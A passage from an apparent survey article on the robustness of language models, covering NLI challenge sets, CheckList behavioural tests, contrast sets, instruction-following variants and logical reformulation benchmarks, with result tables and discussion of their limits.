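| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 examples | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompt only | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 examples | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Prompt only | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |

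The fine-tuned models score almost the same on SNLI, but on the hard sets the language models beat DeBERTa-large by 11 to 17 points with less than 2% of its training data. Stacey and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using encoders as the baseline in robustness research.

ANLI exaggerates this gap because its writers wrote two of the three rounds to fool RoBERTa models. RoBERTa-large scored 28% on round 3, below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. On the other hard sets, DeBERTa-large averages 53% and the language models average 59% to 66%. On WANLI, DeBERTa-large does about as well as the language models. The newer models therefore do have an advantage, but it is smaller than the averages with ANLI suggest. It also can't be attributed to size alone, since the newer models had far more pretraining too.

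More surprisingly, fine-tuning made Gemini and GPT-4o-mini worse on the hard sets. Gemini scored 76.9% on them when prompted without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered that score by 11 points, while raising its score on SNLI by 10. Its largest losses were on implied meanings, where it fell from 85% to 59%, and on causes and effects, where it fell from 92% to 76%. GPT-4o-mini lost 5 points on the hard sets and 3 on the easier ones. Both models improved on MNLI, which resembles SNLI, so fine-tuning helped on some data from a new source.

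Training on more examples didn't restore the lost accuracy. GPT-4o-mini averaged 59.7% on the hard sets after training on 5,000 examples and 59.6% after both 10,000 and 20,000. Switching to MNLI, which draws on a wider range of sources than SNLI, lowered the average to 56.8%.

The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning is weaker because the prompts contained three worked examples with written-out reasoning, while SNLI's training examples have only an answer. Fine-tuning may have harmed the models partly by teaching them to answer without reasoning first. The prompted scores also come from a single run. But an 11-point drop is large, and it agrees with the question-answering results of Awadalla and colleagues, whose models also became less robust as they trained on more examples.

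### Choosing better training examples

Customers who fine-tune a commercial model can't change the training procedure, but they can choose the data. Stacey and colleagues kept the total at 10,000 examples and replaced up to 15% of them, either with harder examples from SNLI or with new ones that the language model wrote.

The best way to pick examples was to choose those the fine-tuned model was least certain about. This raised GPT-4o-mini's average on the hard sets by 1.5 points in the main experiment and 0.9 points in a larger one with 20 runs. Joining three statements about the same passage into one added 1.2 points, and asking the model to rate each example's difficulty added 0.8.

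Training on the examples that the model got wrong did not help. Stacey and colleagues inspected 50 of these by hand and disagreed with the given answer for 54% of them, compared with 4% for ordinary SNLI examples. Many of the model's "errors" were probably mistakes in the data, so this method trained the model on wrong answers.

Short examples written by the model itself raised GPT-4o-mini's average on the easier sets from 79.6% to 83.3%, but slightly lowered its average on the hard ones. Stacey and colleagues thought these examples were too simple. They then had the model write four-sentence passages with statements that depended on several parts of the passage, and kept an example only if the model gave the same answer eight times. These examples raised the hard-set average by 1.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 for Gemini, but lowered it by 1.2 for Command R.

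These remedies recovered only about a quarter of the performance lost to fine-tuning. With the best one, Gemini reached 68.7% on the hard sets, 8 points below its score without fine-tuning. A developer who expects difficult or varied input may get better results by improving the prompt than by fine-tuning such a model.

### Asking the model to explain every answer

Honda and Oka took that approach, giving each model eight examples and comparing three versions of the prompt. The first contained only the answers, and the second added an explanation of each right answer. The third explained every possible answer, including the wrong ones, and added instructions to do the same for the new question before choosing the answer with the most valid reasoning. GPT-4o wrote all the explanations from a few samples.

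The table shows the first and third versions. Each score is an average over four draws of examples and test questions, with up to 500 questions per draw.

| Model | Prompt | HANS | ANLI, round 3 | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Answers only | 88.1 | 61.6 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o | Every answer explained | 88.9 | 67.7 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Answers only | 86.9 | 64.1 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Every answer explained | 88.4 | 67.1 | 69.8 |
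| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Answers only | 73.1 | 59.5 | 58.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Every answer explained | 85.4 | 67.4 | 66.4 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | Answers only | 81.0 | 61.3 | 69.5 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | Every answer explained | 84.5 | 63.4 | 75.9 |

All of these scores on ANLI and PAWS are well above the best results of the fine-tuned models in Gupta and colleagues' study, though the test samples differ. The commercial models still got at least one in nine HANS pairs wrong. The small open model Phi-4 scored higher on PAWS than any commercial model, so size doesn't explain the differences on that test.

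Much of the gain on ANLI came from having the model reason at all. When Honda and Oka told GPT-4o to think step by step, its score on round 3 rose from 61.6% to 66.0%, and explaining every answer added less than 2 points. GPT-4o tended to choose "neither" when a passage didn't state something outright, and the fuller explanations made it more likely to infer what the passage implied.

The method lowered accuracy on ordinary QQP pairs, from 84% to 79% for GPT-4o and from 81% to 71% for Phi-4. This may be because the prompt makes models more likely to find some difference between two sentences, which helps on PAWS but hurts on ordinary pairs. With a weaker model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the method raised the HANS score from 75% to 82% but lowered the PAWS score from 49% to 42%.

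### ANLI and HANS in 2026

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models on ANLI in November 2026. The reasoning model Grok 4.7 scored highest, averaging 77.9% over the three rounds, but they gave it only the first 400 questions of each task. Qwen3.8-27B scored 75.2%, GPT-4o 71.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 57.7%. They did not test the newest models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

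Even the best of these models got more than one question in five wrong, but the best scores in Gupta and colleagues' study average only 56% over the same rounds. The low scores may partly reflect the answer format, since every model except Grok had to answer in one word without reasoning first. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could probably do better if allowed to reason.

The versions of OLMo 3 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters were trained on the same data, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of size. The smaller scored 51.4% on ANLI and the larger 61.6%. So size seems to help on ANLI, but the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the larger OLMo by almost 14 points.

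Older weaknesses also persist in newer models after fine-tuning. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) describes LLaMA and Qwen models that learned NLI from a small part of MNLI. A new training method raised their accuracy on HANS, mostly on pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first. The models must have been getting many of those pairs wrong before, as BERT did in 2019.

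Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested whether current models can still use shortcuts in NLI data. They deleted every noun from the sentences, which made many pairs difficult or impossible for people to judge, and measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remained. The seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of it on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. The two OLMo models kept similar shares on MNLI, 68% and 70%, so the larger one was about as able to answer without the nouns as the smaller one.

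The likely reason is that MNLI's second sentences contain clues to the answer. For example, a "not" often signals a contradiction. A simple program given only the second sentence got 54% right on MNLI and 42% to 43% on ANLI, compared with about 33% for guessing. Exposure to the source text during pretraining did not seem to explain the difference.

To check this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had two other language models write new pairs from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026. Some pairs imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known clues. When the nouns were deleted, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the pairs in MNLI's style than on the others. Keeping only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not", reversed this pattern in the seven models tested that way.

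This shows that the models can use the clues, but they don't depend on them. With the sentences intact, they got 93% to 98% of the clue-free pairs right. A high score on MNLI therefore can't show which method a model used or whether the model is robust.

### When people disagree about the answer

Part of the remaining error on NLI tests may come from their answer keys. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, studied ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MNLI. In one pair, the passage is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the statement to judge is "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful". Of the 100 people, 25 said the statement follows from the passage, 26 said it contradicts the passage, and 49 said it does neither.

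A test with a single official answer per pair marks a model wrong for agreeing with the other 51 people. If many pairs are like this, even a perfect reader can't reach 100%. ChaosNLI can't show how common they are, because it was deliberately built from pairs on which only three of the five original judges had agreed.

Some disagreements are mistakes, but others come from reasonable differences in reading. *VariErr*, a dataset that *EVADE* (2025) describes, separates the two by having people explain their answers and then judge whether each explanation supports the answer. Test makers can't easily find disputed pairs by their grammar. Choi checked whether words such as "not", "every" and "most" predicted disagreement, and they accounted for only a few percent of the variation between pairs.

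Scores on SNLI and MNLI are consistent with such a ceiling. The fine-tuned encoders and language models in Stacey and colleagues' study differ greatly in ability, yet all scored between 91% and 93% on SNLI. Grok 4.7 got only 72% on MNLI but 98% on the new pairs in MNLI's style. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only new pairs on which the volunteers' answers matched the intended one, so disputed answers in MNLI could account for much of that difference. The new pairs may also be easier.

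If so, part of what a model learns from fine-tuning on SNLI is how SNLI's judges settled unclear cases. That would raise its SNLI score without improving its inference, and could lower its score on sets whose makers settled such cases differently.

ANLI has disputable answers too. Honda and Oka describe a question about the language of a film that had competed for the Academy Award for Best Foreign Language Film. GPT-4o inferred that the film was not in English, which seems reasonable, but the official answer was different. A few such cases don't show how high a perfect reader would score on ANLI. Grok's 78% suggests that a perfect reader would score at least that high, so disputed answers can't be the main reason earlier models scored around 50%. They also can't explain why Gemini lost 11 points on the hard sets after fine-tuning, because it answered the same questions before and after.

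## Do accurate models pass simple tests of basic skills?

Challenge sets collect examples that are hard for models, whereas CheckList uses examples so easy that a model fit for the task should get almost all of them right. Errors are then hard to blame on difficulty, and because each test covers one skill, the tester also learns which skill is missing.

### How CheckList works

The tester starts by listing the skills a task needs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten to consider, including vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, names, negation, the order of events, pronouns, and who did what to whom. These skills form the rows of a grid, and three types of test form the columns. The tester tries to fill as many cells as possible with tests.

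To produce examples quickly, the tester writes a template with gaps, such as "I (negation) (positive verb) the (thing)", and a list of words for each gap. A program fills in every combination. With ten options for each gap, this template would give 1,000 sentences, including "I didn't love the food". A language model can suggest words for a gap, and the tester removes any that don't fit. The program runs the model being tested on all the sentences and reports its failure rate, the share it gets wrong.

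The three types of test are easy to see in duplicate detection, where a model decides whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers, such as "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?", which are not duplicates. An invariance test might replace "Hillary Clinton" with "Nicole Perez" in both questions, which should not affect the answer. A directional expectation test might change the name in only one of two duplicate questions about Donald Trump, and the model should then stop calling them duplicates.

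Invariance and directional tests compare a model's answers before and after a change to the input, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer to the original and can use real text that nobody has labelled.

### What the first tests found

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran CheckList on three commercial services that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, which they had fine-tuned on film reviews. The table gives some of the failure rates, in percent.

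| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Replacing one place name with another | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

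The standard test did not reveal these weaknesses. About 18% of the film reviews in its validation set contain a negation, and BERT and RoBERTa got 92% and 94% of those right. Real reviews probably contain other clues to the writer's opinion that the template sentences lack.

BERT and RoBERTa both scored 91% on QQP, the standard dataset for detecting duplicate questions, which was better than people do. Yet BERT failed 98% of pairs that differed only in whether they said "before" or "after". When one question was active and the other passive, RoBERTa failed 99% of the pairs that meant the same thing and 100% of those that didn't. Guessing would have got about half right, so RoBERTa must have learned something that led it to the wrong answers.

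A larger version of BERT, fine-tuned for reading comprehension, had an F1 score of 93 on SQuAD. But it failed every example of a test that asked, for instance, who is not an actor if Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor.

Even experienced testers had missed such errors. Microsoft's team found many new bugs in its service in about five hours of testing with CheckList, even though the service had many customers and had already been through several rounds of fixes.

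### Nineteen models on 53 tests

All 19 models that Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned to detect duplicate questions scored above 89% on QQP. Their accuracy on the 53 CheckList tests for the same task was much lower and varied widely. The smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, scored only 51%, about the same as random guessing.

The table shows how the best model in each family did on the 53 tests. The last two columns compare models of different sizes within each family. A "steady gain" means that the largest version beat the smallest by at least 10 points, with no drop of 3 points or more as size increased.

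| Best model | Tests at 95% or above | Tests below 60% | Tests with a steady gain | Tests with a drop of 10+ points between sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 355M | 24 | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| DeBERTa, 435M | 24 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-2, 1.6B | 14 | 19 | 4 | 10 |
| OPT, 6.7B | 18 | 17 | 5 | 20 |
| T5, 11.3B | 24 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

No model reached 95% on more than 24 tests, about 45% of the total. T5, which has 26 times as many parameters as DeBERTa, reached 95% on the same number of tests as DeBERTa but had fewer very low scores.

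On reading comprehension, the models also did worse on CheckList than on SQuAD itself, and here too the gains from size levelled off.

### Are the sentences and answers fair?

On seven of the 53 tests, no model scored above 60%. The models seem to have clearly failed three of these. In one, they had to recognise that "Is Elizabeth beating Adam?" and "Is Adam beating Elizabeth?" are different questions. In another, they had to distinguish being an educator or an accountant from being both. The third changes Hillary Clinton to Diana Clinton in one question of a pair.

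The other four are more doubtful. One test changes "500 and 1000 Rupee" notes to "500 and 931" in one question, which a human reader might take for a mistake. Another treats as duplicates two questions about whether it is normal for animals to eat soy, although one asker mentions a pet cat and the other a pet monkey.

The remaining two have answers that contradict their titles. According to one title, becoming less hopeful is the same as becoming more hopeless, but the answer listed for that pair is "not duplicates". Either the list contains a misprint or the scoring marked correct answers as wrong. A few bad tests can't explain the overall result, because even the best models scored below 95% on 29 tests.

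Critics also object that template sentences don't resemble what people write. *AEON* (2022) presents a program that filters out unnatural test sentences because they rarely occur in real use. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of hand-built tests, but reply that templates let a tester isolate one skill, and that invariance and directional tests can use real text, such as the airline tweets in their experiments. An unnatural sentence can also reveal a real gap in a model's skills. Few people would write "The food is not poor", but a model that labels it negative is handling "not" incorrectly.

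Test makers can also have people check their sentences. *HateCheck* (2020), a similar set of tests for hate speech detectors, had five people judge each of its 3,901 examples. At least four of the five agreed with the intended answer on 99.4% of the examples, and no example struck more than one person as unrealistic. This shows that template tests can have clear answers, but not that the duplicate-question tests do. Test makers can also replace the templates. In *SYNTHEVAL* (2024), a language model writes varied sentences, and people then look for patterns in the ones that seem to cause trouble.

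### Would more size help?

Larger models generally did better on CheckList, but Gupta and colleagues found that the improvement flattened out within each family. The best OPT model had 6.7 billion parameters, not 12.8 billion. Smaller versions had already passed many of the tests that large models passed.

On some tests, a model scored at least 10 points lower than the next smaller version. This happened least with RoBERTa and DeBERTa, but each comes in only two sizes, which allows just one comparison per test. GPT-2, whose four sizes allow three comparisons, had such drops on ten tests.

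Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned the newer LLaMA-2 and Tülu-2, and neither did better than the largest T5. They concluded that there was "scant evidence" that making models even larger would help.

That fairly describes their results, but the results are weak evidence about much larger models. The largest models in the study, LLaMA-2 and Tülu-2 at 13 billion parameters, are only slightly larger than T5, so comparing them with T5 mainly tests whether newer pretraining helps.

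The plateau may also come from the training data. All the models learned the task from QQP, and if few of its pairs depend on who is beating whom, training on it would do little more to teach a larger network that distinction than a small one. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues fixed errors on HANS by adding the right training examples, without making the models larger. The results therefore suggest that fine-tuning a larger model on QQP is a poor way to fix these failures, but they don't show how a larger model would do if it were given instructions instead.

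### Similar tests on newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the original CheckList suites on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from new tests built on the same ideas.

Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, adapted CheckList for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They took 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions, edited them to test different skills, and checked whether the models' answers changed as expected. The models had to answer in one word, so they could not write out their reasoning.

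With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed 84% to 88% of the tests on chat messages, and Gemini passed 74% to 90%. On the yes-or-no questions, the models had the most trouble with negation. Even with a passage of background information, GPT-4o passed 84% of the negation tests and Gemini passed 64%, while both passed at least 86% of the tests for every other skill.

For some of these failures, the expected answer may be debatable. One edit changed "common" to "not uncommon", which means much the same thing, but the test's general rule was that negation should reverse the answer. In one of the clearer failures, GPT-4o answered "no" when asked whether an anchovy born in 2020 could survive the 25th US census, but "yes" when the same question began "Considering an anchovy born in 2020". Each task has only 50 items, so one changed answer moves a score by 2 points, and small differences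 between the models mean little.

A much larger test of negation gives worse results. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "never" or a similar expression into questions from six existing datasets. This is close to a directional test, because the answer should change. For example, a model that answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Spain should name something else when asked what is *not* the capital.

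The results include only questions that a model had first answered correctly. The eight models then repeated that answer in 37% to 71% of cases. The table shows how often each model changed its answer, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Changed its answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 39.1% |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 46.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 52.9% |
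| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 62.6% |

The three Gemma models extend the evidence on size beyond 13 billion parameters, and their gains show no sign of levelling off. But the trend isn't smooth. On puzzles about the relationships between fictional people, the rate fell from 66% for the 4-billion version to 50% for the 12-billion version, then rose to 70% for the largest. Gemma 27B also did better than both commercial models, although neither is among the strongest models of late 2026.

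The objection about unnatural sentences is especially strong here because people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain. A model may treat the "not" as a mistake and answer as if it weren't there. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to screen the questions for grammar, ambiguity and changes of meaning, which removed 17% of them, but a grammatical question can still look like a mistake.

Their other results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Models often had a default answer to negated questions, and they repeated the original answer much more often when it was also the default. Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four open models and found that "not" weakens the original answer and strengthens a default alternative of the same type, such as another city. When a model is very confident in its original answer, the weakening may not be enough to change it.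 The six open models did repeat the original answer more often when they were more confident in it.

### Ten versions of one instruction

Following simple instructions is another basic skill, and a computer can check the result without relying on anyone's judgement. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, started from IFEval, a test of 541 prompts with requirements such as a minimum word count or an answer entirely in capitals. They had a language model write nine "cousins" of each prompt, three of each kind:

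- A rewording keeps the same task and requirements.
- A distractor adds a requirement that doesn't conflict with the original ones.
- A reconfiguration changes a detail, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", or sets a different task with the same requirement.

A model gets credit for a group only if it meets the checked requirements in all ten prompts. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. GPT-5 did best, but its score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on the groups of ten. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in its family, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%, a loss of 62% of its original score.

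Some of this drop comes from the stricter, worst-case scoring. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 would have got all ten right only 66% of the time.

For a better baseline, Dong and colleagues gave four models the original prompt ten times, with some randomness in how the models chose their words. The last two columns show how often each model answered correctly all ten times.

| Model | Original prompt, once | Original prompt, ten times | Ten different versions |
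|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

All four models did 12 to 18 points worse on different versions of a prompt than on repeats of one prompt, so changing the prompt caused errors beyond those from the models' ordinary inconsistency. Rewording was the easiest change for most models. GPT-5 got the original and all three rewordings right in 90% of groups, compared with 87% for distractors and 89% for reconfigurations.

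Some of the new prompts may be faulty. An automatic checker caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, which suggests that few faulty prompts got through. GPT-5's score also shows that at least 78% of the groups can be solved, but the rest could still be flawed.

Larger models were generally more reliable, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat the 32-billion-parameter one on groups of ten. Training also mattered, as Llama 3.3 scored 14 points higher than Llama 3.1 although both have 70 billion parameters. More reasoning usually helped, especially for GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable.

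Dong and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on similar groups of prompts, which raised its score on the groups of ten from 35% to more than 45%. Training on general instructions lowered the score slightly. It was simpler and more effective to let the model write several answers and have a program pick one that met the requirements. With three tries per prompt, even Qwen3-4B scored higher than Llama 3.3 did with one. This method works for word counts and capital letters, but no such program exists for most requests.

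## Do models get every version of a question right, or only the familiar one?

Contrast sets, like Dong and colleagues' groups of ten prompts, give a model credit only if it answers every version in a group correctly. But the edits in a contrast set usually change the right answer, so a model that overlooks the edit and repeats its first answer will fail.

### One film review, edited to reverse its verdict

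In one example, Gardner and colleagues edited a negative IMDB film review to make it positive. In the original, the reviewer grants that the premise is promising and the jokes are plentiful, but complains that "it all fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience". In the edited version, the premise is "perfect", the gags are "hilarious", and the film "creates a deep connection with the audience". The opening remark about the director's ambition and the mention of offbeat humour stay the same. A classifier that relies on these unchanged parts would give both reviews the same label and get one wrong.

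As a formula, with *f*(*x′*) for the model's answer to version *x′* and *y′* for the right one, a model's consistency is:

consistency = (number of groups in which *f*(*x′*) = *y′* for every version) / (number of groups)

Suppose each group contains four versions of a question, and a model gets each version right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, its consistency, the share of groups it gets entirely right, is 0.95^4, or about 81%. Consistency can range from 80%, if no two errors share a group, to 95%, if the errors all fall in the same groups. So a model with 95% accuracy on the original questions and a consistency well below 80% must be less accurate on the edited versions than on the originals.

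### What the models of 2020 missed

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. Most edits took an expert one to three minutes, so a thousand examples took about a week. For each dataset, they tested a model at or near the best of its time. The table shows results for six of the ten datasets, as F1 scores for DROP and Quoref and as percentages of correct answers for the rest.

| Dataset | What the model must do | Original questions | Edited questions | Consistency |
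|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Tell positive reviews from negative ones | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Count, sort or calculate from a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Work out whom or what a word refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Apply a passage's information to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO | Judge how long or how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

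When BERT failed an IMDB group, it appears to have almost always given both reviews the same label. Each group has one original and one edited review with opposite correct labels, so a single error leaves both with the same label. BERT misjudged about 6% of the originals and 16% of the edited reviews, and it failed 22% of the groups. Because the two error rates add up to the group failure rate, almost every failed group must have contained exactly one error.

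DROP provides more direct evidence of a shortcut. Its crowd workers usually asked about events in the order the passage mentions them, so a model can often tell which came first without understanding the dates. The model's F1 score was 47 on edits that changed the order of events and 68 on edits that added a step of reasoning, even though an extra step should make a question harder for any reader.

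Team members also tested themselves on four of the datasets, using examples that other members had edited. Their accuracy dropped by 0.4 points on IMDB and 3 points on ROPES, far less than the models' accuracy did. On Quoref it dropped by 7 points, almost half of the model's 15-point loss, so those edits probably made the questions harder.

### Flan-T5 and its successors

Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5 on eight of these datasets and on CondaQA, a later contrast set about negation. Flan-T5's training had included the training data for every dataset except CondaQA, so it had a better chance of doing well than most prompted models.

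The model's consistency was well below its accuracy on every dataset. It was much more consistent than the 2020 models on ROPES, Quoref, MC-TACO and IMDB, but its consistency was high only on IMDB. On BoolQ and DROP, it was more accurate than the 2020 models, but its consistency did not improve as much. Much of the progress on those two datasets was therefore limited to the original questions.

Gupta and colleagues asked Flan-T5 to write out its reasoning. This didn't raise its consistency on any dataset when the model wrote one solution per question. When it wrote several and the researchers took the most common answer, consistency rose only on MC-TACO and on MATRES, a dataset about the order of events.

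The newer Llama-2 and Tülu-2 were less consistent on average than Flan-T5. Tülu-2 did better than Flan-T5 only on PERSPECTRUM, where a model decides whether an argument supports a claim. On BoolQ and ROPES, Tülu-2 was less consistent even though the two were almost equally accurate. Flan-T5's training on these tasks may explain its lead, so the comparison doesn't show that newer pretraining made models worse.

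Results from 2025 show more progress with stronger models, but a large gap remains. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) tested o3-mini and Llama 3.3 in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* In CondaQA, a model answers the same question about four versions of a passage. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards. An edited version lists the guitar among the things destroyed.

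| Test | People | o3-mini | Llama 3.3, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA, original passages | 91.9 | 72.4 | 78.8 |
| CondaQA, all four versions right | 81.6 | 45.9 | 48.5 |
| DROP, original questions (F1) | 96.4 | 84.3 | 70.9 |
| DROP, whole group right | not tested | 53.5 | 35.5 |

*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) reports a CondaQA consistency of 2.2% for a fine-tuned BERT and 13.6% for RoBERTa. The two newer models do far better without fine-tuning on CondaQA, but they still get all four versions right much less often than people do. On DROP, Llama 3.3 is no more consistent than the specialised model from 2020.

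The CondaQA scores may overstate the models' consistency, because the models saw all four passages in one conversation and could compare them. When Gill and colleagues used a separate conversation for each passage, consistency fell to 40% for o3-mini and 36% for Llama 3.3. A user normally supplies only one version, so these lower figures are closer to ordinary use.

Some of the edits may be faulty. In a small study, NLP researchers judged that only 61% of the original edits to what a negation covers, like the one about the guitar, followed CondaQA's guidelines. But people got 82% of the groups entirely right, so faulty edits can't explain most of the gap between people and models.

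Size helps a lot on some tests of this kind. *Lost with a Map* (2026) tests models on pairs of conversations in which different values are currently correct. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters chose the right value in 43% of conversations, but got both conversations right in only 2.7% of pairs, compared with about 19% if its errors had been independent. It must therefore have got exactly one right in most pairs, as it would if it chose the same value both times. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model got both right in 60% of pairs.

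### Five versions of a logic question

Contrast-set edits often change the facts in a passage, so a model may fail because it misreads the new facts. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, instead kept the facts the same and changed how a question expresses them. Their benchmark, CRTBench, has 350 families of questions, 50 for each of seven types of reasoning. Each family contains a base question and four reformulations, for a total of 1,750 questions.

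The premises of one base question are that the ground is wet if it is raining, and that it is raining. The question is whether the ground is wet. The table shows how each reformulation changes this base question.

| Reformulation | Right answer | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Contrapositive | Yes | The rule becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining" |
| Double negation | Yes | The question becomes "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" |
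| Negation flip | No | The question becomes "Is the ground not wet?" |
| Passive voice | Yes | The question becomes "Is the ground made wet?" |

Some families use one of two other reformulations. De Morgan's laws turn "not both A and B" into "not A or not B". A quantifier rewrite changes a statement with a word such as "all" or "some" into an equivalent one, so "All dogs bark" becomes "There is no dog that doesn't bark".

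Gu and Chen ran the tests in April 2026. The models had to choose "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined", and a family counted as consistent only if all five answers were right. The table also shows base accuracy to the fifth power, which is the share of families that would be consistent if errors were independent and every version were as easy as the base question. "High" means that they set the model to reason at length. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini otherwise ran with reasoning switched off.

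| Model | Base accuracy | Expected from independent errors | Actual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 94.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high | 96.0% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 94.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high | 92.9% | 69.2% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 77.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 85.4% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 93.2% | 96.9% |

The reformulations must have been harder for GPT-5.4-mini than the base questions. If it had been 98.9% accurate on all five versions, its consistency would have been at least 94.5%, even if every error had fallen in a different family. Its actual consistency was 60.3%, so its average accuracy on the reformulations can't have been above about 90%.

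Gu and Chen stress that every model's consistency was lower than its base accuracy. This was almost inevitable, because a family counts as consistent only if the base answer is also right. It is more informative to compare each model's consistency with the figure expected if its errors were spread randomly across families. Only GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning switched off fell below that figure. The other models' errors were concentrated in fewer families than chance would predict, so their overall scores don't show that reformulating a question made it harder.

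GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were equally accurate on the base questions, but the share of question families on which the model was consistent was 26 percentage points higher for GPT-5.4. An ordinary test of base questions would not have shown this difference. But size alone doesn't determine consistency, since o4-mini, a small model trained to reason, was more consistent than GPT-5.4. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models are also more consistent across rewordings when they are larger or reason at length, but that they still change many answers.

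### Which reformulations cause the errors?

The next table shows how often each model got both the base question and a given reformulation right, in percent.

| Model | Contrapositive | Double negation | Negation flip | De Morgan | Quantifier rewrite | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 100 | 90.0 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 100 | 70.0 | 98.0 |
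| GPT-5.4 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 100 | 91.7 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 100 | 78.3 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 93.3 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 100 | 83.1 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 100 | 90.0 | 99.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini had the most trouble with contrapositives. It failed the contrapositive in about 80 of the 290 families that have one, and these make up more than half of its 139 inconsistent families. It made almost no errors on passive-voice versions, so a change of wording alone doesn't explain the failures.

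Using the contrapositive may also make a question harder. The original rain question takes one obvious step, from rain to wet ground. With the contrapositive, a reader has to suppose that the ground is dry, see that it then couldn't be raining, and reject the supposition. A model's wrong answer may come from failing to treat the two rules as equivalent, or only from a mistake in the longer argument.

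### More reasoning fixed some errors and caused others

Setting GPT-5.4-mini to reason at length raised its consistency from 60% to 85%, mostly by correcting its errors on contrapositives and double negations. Telling it to think step by step raised the score by only 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error. Written-out reasoning had also not helped Flan-T5.

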